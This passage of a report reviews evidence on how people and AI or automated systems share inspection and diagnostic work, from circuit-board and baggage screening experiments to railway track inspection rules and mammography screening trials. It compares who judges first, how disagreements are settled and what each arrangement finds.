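The circuit-board experiment is the most direct evidence on what happens when people can see a machine's results, because the students believed that a robot had made the marks. It fits with the complacency that Parasuraman and colleagues found in people who relied on software to watch gauges. But a 2020 experiment, in which people packed gift bags alone, with another person or with a robot, found no loss of output in either kind of team, although participants tended to report less effort when they worked with the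 robot.

The evidence on hidden results comes from experiments in which the partners were human strangers and participants knew nothing about their reliability. A factory worker usually knows that the company bought its inspection machine because it performs well. That knowledge might lead the worker to inspect less carefully even without seeing the machine's results, but none of these experiments tested this.

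The extra time that first inspectors took may not carry over to working with a machine either. They expected a colleague to see their marks, whereas a worker may not care how a machine assesses theirs. A supervisor who regularly compared the worker's results with the machine's might restore some of the pressure to be careful.

We also can't assume that combining a person's results with an AI's would bring the same gain. If their misses were independent, two people working alone would find about 64% of the targets between them. The pairs with hidden marks found 71%, because each member found more than people working alone did, not because the two were especially good at covering each other's misses. With an AI partner, the gain would depend more on how much its errors overlap with the person's.

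### Why hiding the result protects effort, and what it costs

An inspector who can't see the machine's marks can't get used to them being correct, or treat an unmarked area as cleared by the machine. The inspector also regularly encounters defects, including those the machine has found. By contrast, an inspector who works after the machine adds something only when it fails. If it rarely fails, careful and careless searches usually give the same result, so the inspector gets little feedback on whether the effort is worthwhile.

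In the laboratory, hiding the marks added hardly any search time. The students who worked after the robot took as long as those who worked alone, and pairs in the letter search spent about 15 seconds per image with the marks hidden and 16 with them shown. Showing the marks saves labor only if it allows people to skip part of the search.

A company may want that. Students needed about 75 minutes to search all 320 circuit boards independently, and the robot marked defects on only about 80 of them. Checking just those boards would take roughly 20 minutes, saving about 55, but would leave nearly all the robot's misses undiscovered.

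Someone also has to compare the two sets of results. At the detection rates in the experiment, the robot would mark about 18 defects that the person missed, and the person would mark about four that the robot missed. A tie-breaker would therefore have about 22 real defects to look at, plus any false alarms.

### Rare targets and airport baggage

Airport security officers search X-ray images for weapons and explosives that almost no passenger carries. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, measured how rarity affects such a search by asking volunteers to find tools among other objects in artificial images of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Unlike the vigilance decrement, which depends on how long someone has been watching, this effect depends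 on how often targets appear. Wolfe and colleagues later found the same effect in newly trained airport screeners.

A machine that inspects first can make targets even rarer. Suppose it detects 95% of the dangerous bags and removes them, and an officer searches the rest. The officer now sees one-twentieth as many dangerous bags as before and will probably miss a larger share of them. If both search every bag separately, the officer sees as many dangerous bags as before. This avoids the added misses, which could occur even if the officer tried equally hard in both arrangements.

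Airports can also use software that inserts images of fake weapons into the X-rays of real bags, Cymek explains, so that officers find something more often. A factory could do the same with images of faulty boards from which it had removed the machine's marks, and would also learn how many of the machine's misses its workers catch. Cymek suggests that new screeners spend a period inspecting after a partner who is good but visibly imperfect, so that they see that a second search can find what the first one missed.

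Most baggage machines raise alarms but do not remove bags, so airports must decide who resolves an alarm. *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler et al., 2018) compared three arrangements with officers from two international airports. In the first, officers searched without help. In the second, they saw an explosives detector's alarms and decided on screen whether each was justified. In the third, the detector's alarms automatically sent bags for further checks. Experienced officers were already good at finding complete bombs on their own, and the detector improved only their detection of explosive material without the other parts of a bomb. With the detector, officers with less than a year's experience became better at finding both.

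The human and the machine together detected the most when alarms led automatically to further checks, though there were slightly more false alarms. An officer who can dismiss an alarm on screen can dismiss a correct one. Automatic referral works like the rule of scrapping any board that either inspector rejects, except that a suspect bag is examined again, so a false alarm does much less harm.

### Railway track

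American railways already use both a machine and people to inspect the same track. The machine, a track geometry measurement system, travels on a train and measures the shape and position of the rails, including the distance between them. Human inspectors walk the track or ride along it slowly and look for damage of any kind. Federal rules generally require them to inspect busy track twice a week.

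Regulators have changed their minds about whether machine runs should replace some visual inspections. From 2018, railways tested various combinations of machine runs and fewer visual inspections. In October 2024, the Federal Railroad Administration (2024) proposed to require machine runs in addition to visual inspections. The Association of American Railroads, which represents the large freight companies, asked in April 2025 for permission to cut visual inspections to two a month. That December, the Federal Railroad Administration (2025) allowed railways to cut them to one a week for five years if the machine covers the main track and sidings at least monthly.

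Under the permission, a qualified person has to review the machine's data, and someone has to verify each defect on the track. The railway must act on the most serious defects as soon as they are validated, and on all others within 24 hours. If the machine finds more than 2 defects per 100 miles, or more than 0.1 of the most serious kind, visual inspections return to their normal frequency until the numbers fall. Only geometry defects count toward these limits, so a rise in defects that only people can see would not trigger them, although the railway would have to report any derailment.

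Railroads and the track workers' union, BMWED, give very different figures for what machines and people find. The Association of American Railroads' *AAR ATI Waiver Request Fact Sheet* (2025) cites a test in which the machine found 200 times more defects than visual inspection. *Trains* reports that these were geometry defects, found in a trial by the railway BNSF. According to BMWED, machines can detect only 26% of track defects, and only a person can detect the other 74%.

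Both claims could be true, because the railways' figure covers the defects that the machine measures and the union's covers all defects. The railways' association accepts that people are better at judging vegetation, turnouts (where a train changes track) and frogs (where one rail crosses another). But it argues in *How Autonomous Track Inspection Improves Freight Rail Safety* that faults in the ties, spikes and stone bed usually also show up as geometry defects. The Transportation Trades Department, a federation of transport unions, responds in *Transportation Labor Opposes Rail Industry's Dangerous Push to Weaken Track Inspections* (2025) that inspectors also spot problems before they become defects. The unions support using the machines in addition to the existing visual inspections.

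The railways' best evidence of a safety benefit is that defects fell where they ran the machines more often. *Trains* reports that their defect ratio fell from 3.08 before the trials to 0.24. More frequent measurement probably led to earlier repairs. But the decline doesn't show that the railways could safely drop visual inspections, because they changed the frequency of machine and visual inspections at the same time, and some never went below the legal minimum of visual inspections during the trials.

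The new permission should provide better evidence, but only from railways that use it. FreightWaves' *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests* reported that the freight railway CSX planned to start in July 2026 on more than 3,000 miles of route. BMWED (2026) argues that the first monthly reports, from BNSF and Union Pacific, do not show earlier detection of defects, though a month is too short to tell.

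A Norfolk Southern line in Pennsylvania had four derailments in 2026, two of them after the permission to reduce visual inspections took effect there in August. The company told the Altoona Mirror (*Norfolk Southern*, 2026) that it had not reduced visual inspections in the region, so we can't use these derailments to judge whether fewer visual inspections are dangerous.

Congress could end the experiment by passing the *Secure Tracks Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill by Senators Baldwin and Hawley. The bill would require both regular machine runs and two visual inspections a week on most faster main lines. It would also forbid exemptions for any method that cannot detect every type of unsafe defect, which would exclude geometry machines.

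The Reason Foundation's *Expanding automated track inspection can improve rail safety*, a comment supporting the railways' request, reports that inspectors' time on the track fell by only about a quarter when visual inspections were halved to one a week. It predicts that inspectors will spend more of their time verifying the machine's findings and will use those findings to decide where to look. That would make good use of the machine's measurements, but inspectors who looked mainly where the machine had found problems would be less likely to find the broken parts it cannot detect.

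## Experiments on diagnosis: who judges first, and how two judgments are combined

A doctor who reads a scan with help from an AI can look at the AI's answer first, or write down their own answer before looking. Only the second order gives the doctor an independent judgment. Experiments mostly find that people follow the AI more when they see its answer first. It is much less clear whether this makes the final diagnosis better or worse, which depends on how often the AI is right and on what people do when they disagree with it.

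### X-rays of dogs

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists at a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined the same 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings each showed. An AI scored how likely each finding was and put a red triangle beside any that reached 60%. Eleven radiologists saw the triangles together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their answers first, then saw the triangles and could change their answers.

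Radiologists who saw the triangles from the start reported 71% of the findings that the AI had flagged, compared with 65% for those who answered before seeing the triangles. Most of the difference came from findings that did not need urgent care (76% versus 65%), and the gap was small for critical findings (67% versus 65%). Fogliato and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever information comes first.

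Radiologists who saw the AI's flags at once followed the AI more closely but were barely more accurate, scoring 91% against 90% for those who answered first. The AI alone scored 94%. Only 7% of the possible findings were present, so a radiologist who reported nothing would have scored 93%. The share of real findings missed is more informative. The AI missed 18%, radiologists who saw its flags at once missed 16%, and those who answered first missed 17%. The AI was more accurate overall because it raised fewer false alarms.

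The radiologists who saw the triangles from the start also followed the wrong ones, which helps explain why they gained so little. On findings that specialists usually agree on, they were right 96% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 94% for those who answered first. When the AI was wrong, they were right 62% of the time, compared with 66%. With 19 participants, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

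The eight who answered first hardly used the AI. They changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, and switched to the AI's answer in only about 5% of disagreements. They had some reason to doubt the AI. The researchers had chosen many images on which radiologists disagree, and took the majority view of at least ten radiologists as the correct answer. By that standard, only 52% of the AI's flags were right. A specialist who had just looked for an abnormality and not found it could reasonably ignore such a flag.

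Answering first took no extra time on average (about 190 seconds per image in both groups), although individual speeds varied so much that the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. But radiologists who had answered first were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Parallel execution relies on disagreements to trigger a second look, so a hospital should probably make that second look automatic.

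### A chatbot as first or second opinion

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested the effect of who judges first with 70 American physicians. The paper appeared in 2026, but the physicians took part between December 2024 and January 2025 and used GPT-4, a large language model that newer ones had already surpassed. The researchers had told the model to compare its reasoning with the physician's and comment on both.

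Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then gave a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Other physicians scored each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing where it came from.

One group of physicians pasted the case into the AI system and read its analysis before answering. The other group answered first, using ordinary reference works and web searches. They then pasted in the case with their answers, read the AI's analysis, and kept or revised their answers. Their first answers were also the baseline for physicians without AI.

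| Arrangement | Physicians | Cases scored | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician without AI | 43 | 146 | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | The same 43 | 146 | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 27 | 108 | 85% |
| AI alone | None | 30 | 87% |

Physicians did better with the AI in either order. The three-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but the trial was large enough to detect only differences of about ten points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher. That difference was significant, but it was one of several comparisons in a trial that Everett and colleagues call exploratory.

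When the physicians answered first, their judgment was independent but the AI's was not. The AI was instructed to disregard their answers while making its own analysis, but it sometimes failed to. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases where the physician went first and 3% where the AI did. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports a similar weakness in all 21 models tested. An expert's comments made the right diagnosis more likely to appear among a model's top three, and deliberately misleading comments made it less likely.

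So in each group, whoever went second had already seen the other's answer. The trial doesn't show how well parallel execution would work on these cases. That would be easy to arrange, because the software would only have to let the AI finish its analysis before showing it anything the physician had written.

The physicians changed their minds more readily than the veterinary radiologists. After they saw the AI's analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. They had better reason to consider the AI's view, because the AI alone outscored them by 12 points and explained its disagreements in words instead of showing a triangle. They were also volunteers, and 91% of the trial's participants had said beforehand that they were open to using AI for complex reasoning.

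An earlier trial with the same cases and ordinary GPT-4 found no significant benefit for physicians. Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement to their custom instructions. But 32% of the physicians in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the new one, so experience may explain part of the improvement.

### Anchoring in other tasks

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, once alone and once with an AI's estimate. Their answers moved moderately towards the AI's figure, and more so under time pressure, but the AI still generally improved their performance. Anchoring on an AI's answer is harmful only when that answer is worse than the one the person would have given alone.

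*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports an experiment with 240 trainee teachers. The researcher randomly assigned some of them to judge a teaching scenario before seeing an AI's recommendation, and others to see the recommendation first. Those who judged first were less susceptible to misleading advice. Half of the recommendations were misleading, far more than a hospital would tolerate in a diagnostic AI. The group that judged first also went through a separate review stage, which may itself have helped.

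People may not notice that they are anchoring. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 people AI summaries and customer reviews of products such as a camera and a dog leash. The summaries influenced opinions more when they came before the reviews than after. Participants said the reviews were more helpful, and often underestimated how much the summaries had swayed them. If doctors are similar, a hospital can't rely on asking them whether they are anchoring.

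### Ten datasets recombined

If people who judge first seldom change their minds, someone else could settle the disagreement. Berger and colleagues tested this in *Beyond AI advice* by recombining judgments that other researchers had collected. The ten datasets contain 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. Each dataset includes people judging without AI and people judging with an AI's advice.

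Berger and colleagues took every possible pair of people who had judged the same case without AI, and treated the second person in each pair as a tie-breaker. They then compared the resulting accuracy with that of people who had received the AI's advice.

| Task | Who judged | AI alone | Gain from using a tie-breaker instead of advice (percentage points) | Cases that went to a tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
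| Skin cancer, larger dataset | Dermatologists | 80% | 3.3 | 33% |
| Skin cancer, smaller dataset | Dermatologists | 83% | 4.7 | 35% |
| Colonoscopy videos | Experienced doctors | 79% | 2.2 | 20% |
| Colonoscopy videos | Less experienced doctors | 79% | 1.1 | 25% |
| Deepfake videos | Online participants | 78% | 4.6 | 42% |
| True and false headlines | Online participants | 52% | 3.0 | 48% |
| Criminal rearrest | Online participants | 67% | 5.8 | 38% |
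| Fake hotel reviews | Online participants | 87% | 6.7 | 49% |
| Tone of book reviews | Online participants | 84% | 2.2 | 22% |
| Tone of beer reviews | Online participants | 84% | 0.3 | 30% |

The tie-breaker arrangement was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, with a pooled gain of 4.45 percentage points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The evidence is weak for four of the datasets (headlines, beer reviews, the smaller skin cancer dataset and the less experienced colonoscopy doctors), because their individual intervals included zero. According to the paper's main results, 22% to 49% of cases needed a tie-breaker, but its table gives 20% for the experienced colonoscopy doctors.

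In the five studies that tested the same people with and without advice, the tie-breaker arrangement helped low performers most. It beat advice by 8 points when the first person was among the least accurate third, and by 1.9 points when they were among the most accurate third. The second person's skill mattered even more. Low-performing first judges gained 17 points when the tie-breaker was a high performer, but everyone did slightly worse than with advice when the tie-breaker was a low performer. A hospital with one outstanding specialist and several trainees would therefore do best to let the trainees judge first and send only the disputed cases to the specialist.

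All these results come from recombined data, and nobody in the analysis worked as a tie-breaker. The second person judged the case without knowing that anyone disagreed about it or that their answer would decide it. In practice, a tie-breaker might examine the case more carefully than these people did, and a first judge less carefully.

The tie-breaker arrangement also needs more labor, between 1.2 and 1.5 people per case compared with one for advice. Some of the gain may come simply from consulting another human, and the analysis did not include an arrangement in which advised people could also call on a colleague.

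Berger and colleagues use "AI as adviser" for two different procedures. In the datasets on deepfakes, rearrest and the smaller set of skin cancer images, people first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs. This is parallel execution in which the person who answered first also chooses between the two answers. For these three datasets, the analysis in effect compares letting that person choose with letting a second person choose, which was better by 4.6 to 5.8 points. The results therefore don't support having one doctor both make the first judgment and choose between it and the AI's.

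### When the AI was wrong

The tie-breaker arrangement beat advice by 10.4 percentage points when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the arrangement did 11.9 points worse than advice and 17.2 points worse than people who had no AI. It came out ahead overall because the AI was right on 77% of cases.

The difference comes from how each arrangement handles disagreements. The last column of the next table combines the rates Berger and colleagues report with how often each kind of disagreement occurred. The last row adds a rule of always accepting the AI's answer.

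| Who or what settles the disagreement | Right answer when the AI was right (21% of all cases) | Right answer when the AI was wrong (13% of all cases) | Disagreements settled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tie-breaker | 71% | 47% | About 62% |
| The first person, after seeing the AI's answer | 34% | 80% | About 52% |
| A rule that always accepts the AI's answer | 100% | 0% | About 62% |

Suppose a dermatologist correctly calls a mole harmless and the AI calls it cancer. If the dermatologist sees the AI's advice and makes the final decision, they stick to the right answer four times in five. In the tie-breaker arrangement, a second dermatologist decides, and rejects the AI's answer only 47% of the time, because cases that mislead the AI tend to be hard for people too.

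This is a serious drawback if the human is there mainly to catch the AI's mistakes. Average accuracy hides it because the AI is wrong in only a minority of cases. If the gain of 10.4 points and the loss of 11.9 stayed the same, the tie-breaker arrangement would stop improving accuracy once the AI's own accuracy fell below about 53%. An AI that performs well on average could do that badly on an unusual group of patients. But the gain and loss would probably change. In the headlines dataset, the AI was right only 52% of the time, and the tie-breaker arrangement still came out three points ahead, though that result is uncertain.

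The bottom row of the table raises a different doubt, because on average across the datasets, the tie-breaker settled disagreements no better than always siding with the AI, which needs no people. But in datasets where advised people beat the AI alone, the tie-breaker arrangement beat the AI by more.

### Choosing between one's own answer and the machine's

Letting the first person choose between the two answers would cost less, but it works only if that person can recognise the better one. People who received advice in the ten datasets could do this only to some extent. They accepted 34% of the correct advice that contradicted them and 20% of the wrong advice.

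Combining these rates with the frequency of each kind of disagreement shows that people were right about 73% of the time when they switched to the AI's answer, but only about 43% of the time when they kept their own. They were fairly good at choosing when to switch but did it too seldom. These figures are approximate because, for four of the ten datasets, Berger and colleagues had to estimate the rates by comparing people who had received advice with others who had not.

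Radiologists seem to show the correlation neglect that Amin and colleagues modelled. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen for themselves.

Explaining the AI's reasons did not consistently help people tell right advice from wrong in the 16 conditions Berger and colleagues examined. The explanations included highlighted words and marked areas of an image. The tie-breaker arrangement was more accurate than explained advice in 11 of the 16 conditions, about equal in two and worse in three. The three where it was worse all involved fake hotel reviews, which people alone spotted only 51% of the time, so a human tie-breaker was little better than chance. *AI Consilium* (2026)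 describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not prevent this.

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to forecast outcomes such as how well applicants to a business school would do. A statistical model forecast the same outcomes, and participants chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a cash bonus. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it do better than a person. Seeing the model make mistakes apparently put people off more than its better record attracted them. In a later paper, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

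Dietvorst's participants chose a forecaster for a whole series of cases before seeing the answers, while in parallel execution a doctor compares two answers about one patient. But the doctor sees every case in which the AI disagrees and eventually learns that the AI was wrong in some of them. If doctors react like Dietvorst's participants, working alongside a good AI could make them less willing to accept its answers over time.

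Averaging two judgments may work better than having a person choose between them. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, cite earlier research in which people preferred to pick among several opinions but rarely did better than a simple average. A hospital could average a pathologist's and an AI's estimates of the percentage of tumour cells in an image. It can't average "biopsy" and "no biopsy", but it could average two estimates of the probability of cancer and biopsy if the result is above a set threshold.

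Adding more AIs doesn't remove the difficulty either. Tsuchiya and Baba asked 348 online participants to predict incomes, reoffending and the outcomes of speed dates. Participants answered first, saw the answers of one, three or five AI advisers, and answered again. They were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but five brought no further gain. When the advisers agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people. Each AI was right 70% of the time, and all had learned from the same 500 cases, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it may have seemed to participants.

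### What the meta-analyses found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. According to MIT Sloan, where Malone works, the experiments measured how well people and AI did separately and together. The meta-analysis could therefore test for complementarity, where the two together do better than either alone.

It reports differences as Hedges' g, which measures them in standard deviations so that results on different scales can be averaged. People with AI did better than people without it (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores are normally distributed, a g of −0.23 means that a randomly chosen score from the combination would beat one from the better party alone about 44% of the time.

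*A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) summarises the two opposite results that the average combines. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Decision tasks showed losses on average (g = −0.27), while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, showed gains.

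People who mostly keep their own answers would produce this pattern. Doing so works well for people who are more accurate than the AI, and they can gain by accepting its answer in the few cases where it is obviously right. People who are less accurate than the AI lose by keeping their own answers. The advice-taking rates in the ten datasets fit this explanation, though the meta-analysis doesn't test it directly.

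By October 2026 the same research group had produced a much larger follow-up, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53, from 1,955 effect sizes) but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (g = −0.35, from 171). The newer figure gives no sign that these losses are disappearing. The 2024 meta-analysis might have suggested that they were, because, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) pointed out, it found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023.

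Fewer than one in ten of the effect sizes in *AutoAnalysis* include a measurement of the AI working alone. Most studies can therefore show that AI helps people, but not whether the combination does better than the AI alone. Some of the evidence on diagnosis has the same gap. *AI Consilium* cites a meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues in which clinicians with a language model did better on average than clinicians without one, though the evidence carried substantial risks of bias. A hospital also needs to know how the model does alone to decide whether every case needs a clinician's judgment.

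The results also vary widely between experiments. In *AutoAnalysis*, more than 90% of the variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular hospital or factory. The test for complementarity is also slightly too strict. It compares the combination with the human alone or the AI alone, whichever scored higher in the experiment, and the higher score is a little more likely to have benefited from luck. This makes the combination look somewhat worse than it is.

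A more basic problem is that most experiments on people and AI test neither way of sharing work in its pure form. Most often the AI advises a person, as Gomez and colleagues also found in their review. Participants seldom supervise an AI that goes for long stretches without making mistakes, or judge cases while each party's answer is hidden from the other. The shortfall of 0.23 therefore mainly measures how well people take advice, and a hospital that kept the two judgments separate could do better or worse.

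## Trials and records from cancer screening

Breast screening offers healthy women regular mammograms to find cancer before it causes symptoms. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram separately. If either suspects cancer, a group of radiologists discusses the images and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. This is parallel execution with selection, except that both readers are human. Researchers can have an AI read the mammograms before the two radiologists do, or replace one of them with an AI, and compare the results with those of the established routine.

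Screening also reveals mistakes that would stay hidden in many other jobs. If radiologists miss a growing tumour, a doctor will often diagnose it before the woman's next mammogram, and researchers can count these interval cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that, even with two readers, the German programme found only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016. Radiologists are also scarce, and according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, several countries struggle to provide two for every mammogram.

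### Two places for the AI

When the AI goes first, it gives each mammogram a risk score. Low-scoring mammograms go to one radiologist and high-scoring ones to two, which is the only decision the AI makes by itself. The radiologists see its assessment, including marks on suspicious areas, before they decide. The AI doesn't finish the task, since no woman gets a result until a radiologist has read her mammogram. The radiologist is therefore a gate, in Baum and Laux's terms, and the AI is partly an adviser. The process still resembles a monitor-and-takeover sequence because people check images that a machine has already sorted.

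When the AI replaces one of the two readers, it and the radiologist each assess the mammogram without seeing the other's result. If neither flags it, the woman gets the all-clear. If either does, radiologists discuss the images and decide. This is close to the arrangement in which both do the task and a human chooses, but the radiologists also review mammograms that both readers flagged, and they know which flags came from the AI.

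### Sorting first: the Swedish MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-first screening or to screening by two radiologists without AI. The AI scored mammograms from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the screening results in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) added the interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

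| Result | AI first | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all known cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers per woman screened (95% interval 9% to 51%), with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The trial mainly tested whether screening with AI would lead to more interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI (95% interval 35% lower to 18% higher). This ruled out the 20% increase that the researchers had set as their limit, but it doesn't establish a reduction. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast* nevertheless presented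 the 12% as a reduction.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light before the next screening. Some would have caused harm later, but others might never have done so, and the women who had them would have been treated unnecessarily. Finding harmless cancers would also raise the share of known cancers that screening found, so the rise in that share from 73.8% to 80.5% may overstate the benefit. There is some evidence that many of the extra cancers mattered, since 53 were invasive and about half of the extra in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, were high-grade.

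Women were randomly assigned to AI-first screening, so we can attribute the difference in detection to the new routine as a whole, but we can't tell which part of it was responsible. The radiologists saw the AI's marks, knew whether the risk was high or low, and gave high-scoring mammograms a second reading. They may have looked less carefully at the low-scoring ones, as the circuit-board experiment suggests, but any cancers they missed for that reason were fewer than the additional ones they found.

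The software has also changed since the trial. In *Performance across different versions*, the trial's version gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and a newer version to 93.5%. Both gave that score to about 45% of mammograms from women who later had an interval cancer. Many healthy women also score 10, so the score doesn't prove that these cancers were visible. But it suggests that the AI can sometimes detect what radiologists miss, which makes it useful as a second reader.

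### An alert after the radiologist has decided

The German PRAIM study used AI at two points in the same reading. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed the records of 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. The AI came from Vara, a company with which some of the paper's authors are affiliated. It tagged the least suspicious mammograms as normal in the radiologist's worklist before anyone had read them. It showed a "safety net" alert only if the radiologist judged one of the most suspicious mammograms normal. The alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

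The normal tag works as advice. The safety net is closer to parallel execution, because the radiologist has to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's alert and then chooses between the two. That answer isn't fully independent, since the radiologist can already infer from a missing normal tag that the AI has not cleared the mammogram.

Of the 260,739 women whose mammograms at least one radiologist read with the AI software, 3,959 had a mammogram suspicious enough to trigger the safety net. Radiologists saw its alert in 2,233 cases and accepted it in 1,077 (48%) of them. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, though the second radiologist might have caught some of them.

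The radiologists accepted alerts far more readily than the veterinary radiologists in the earlier experiment, who switched to the AI's answer in about 5% of disagreements. One likely reason is that the German alerts concerned only the most suspicious 1.5% of mammograms, so the radiologists took each one more seriously. Accepting an alert also only sent the case to a discussion and did not commit the radiologist to a diagnosis. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct, but Eisemann and colleagues plan to look for later cancers among the women whose alerts were rejected.

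Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged normal and 30 seconds on those without a tag or an alert. Normal mammograms may be quicker to read anyway, and the researchers couldn't time readings without the AI software. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged mammograms, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the comparison group, where neither radiologist used the AI software to submit a report, they found 25 among 107,164, or 2.3 per 10,000. The lower rate in the AI group could be a sign of complacency, but with so few cancers it could also be due to chance. Both groups sent about 5% of tagged mammograms to discussion, so radiologists in the AI group were not simply accepting the tags.

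The comparison is also less reliable than MASAI's because the radiologists chose when to use the AI software. Some used it to read the mammograms tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, which had a better zoom and made it easier to share notes in discussions. As a result, the AI group contained a larger share of low-risk mammograms, and the researchers had to replace their original analysis.

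| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment gives the most weight to radiologists who often worked both ways, and accounts for whether the AI had tagged the mammogram normal. It roughly doubles the gain in detection and turns a higher recall rate into a slightly lower one. Eisemann and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and checked for leftover bias, finding none, though no such check can exclude every unrecorded reason for choosing one program over the other. Still, the 204 cancers found through the safety net amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, close to the adjusted gain of 1.0, and MASAI found a gain of similar size without needing the adjustment.

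An observational study can also show how people use a system when its use is optional. Some radiologists chose not to use the AI software for the difficult cases, which a trial that required every radiologist to use it would not have shown.

### One radiologist and an AI reading separately

In *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) describe ScreenTrustCAD, a study that tested an AI as a separate reader at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists and the AI each read the mammograms of 55,581 women without seeing each other's results. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed it with the AI's score and marks available. Because all three assessed every woman, the researchers could work out how each combination of readers would have performed.

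| First readers | Mammograms sent to discussion | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

One radiologist and the AI found 11 more cancers than two radiologists, and 73 fewer women were called back for tests. Replacing the second radiologist with the AI would have saved 55,581 readings and added 868 discussions. Working as the only first reader, the AI found nearly as many cancers as two radiologists and roughly halved the recalls, though two people still discussed everything it flagged.

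Subtracting the rows of the table shows what happened in the discussions when the AI and the radiologists disagreed. The AI flagged 1,898 mammograms that both radiologists had cleared. The discussions led to 87 recalls from this group (5%), and 19 of those women had cancer. At least one radiologist flagged 2,840 mammograms that the AI had cleared, which led to 855 recalls (30%) and 23 cancer diagnoses. Mammograms flagged only by radiologists were therefore more than six times as likely to lead to a recall as those flagged only by the AI, although roughly 1% of each group led to a cancer diagnosis.

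Dembrower and colleagues suspect that the radiologists in the discussion were inclined to dismiss the AI's flags because they knew that two colleagues had seen nothing wrong. If so, some of the 1,811 women who were not recalled after such a flag may have had cancer. Alternatively, the radiologists may have been good at recognising the AI's false alarms but too ready to accept those of their colleagues. Only later diagnoses can show which explanation is right, because the women who were not recalled had no further tests. Unlike the tie-breakers in the recombined datasets, these radiologists were making decisions about real patients, so their reluctance to follow the AI is more informative.

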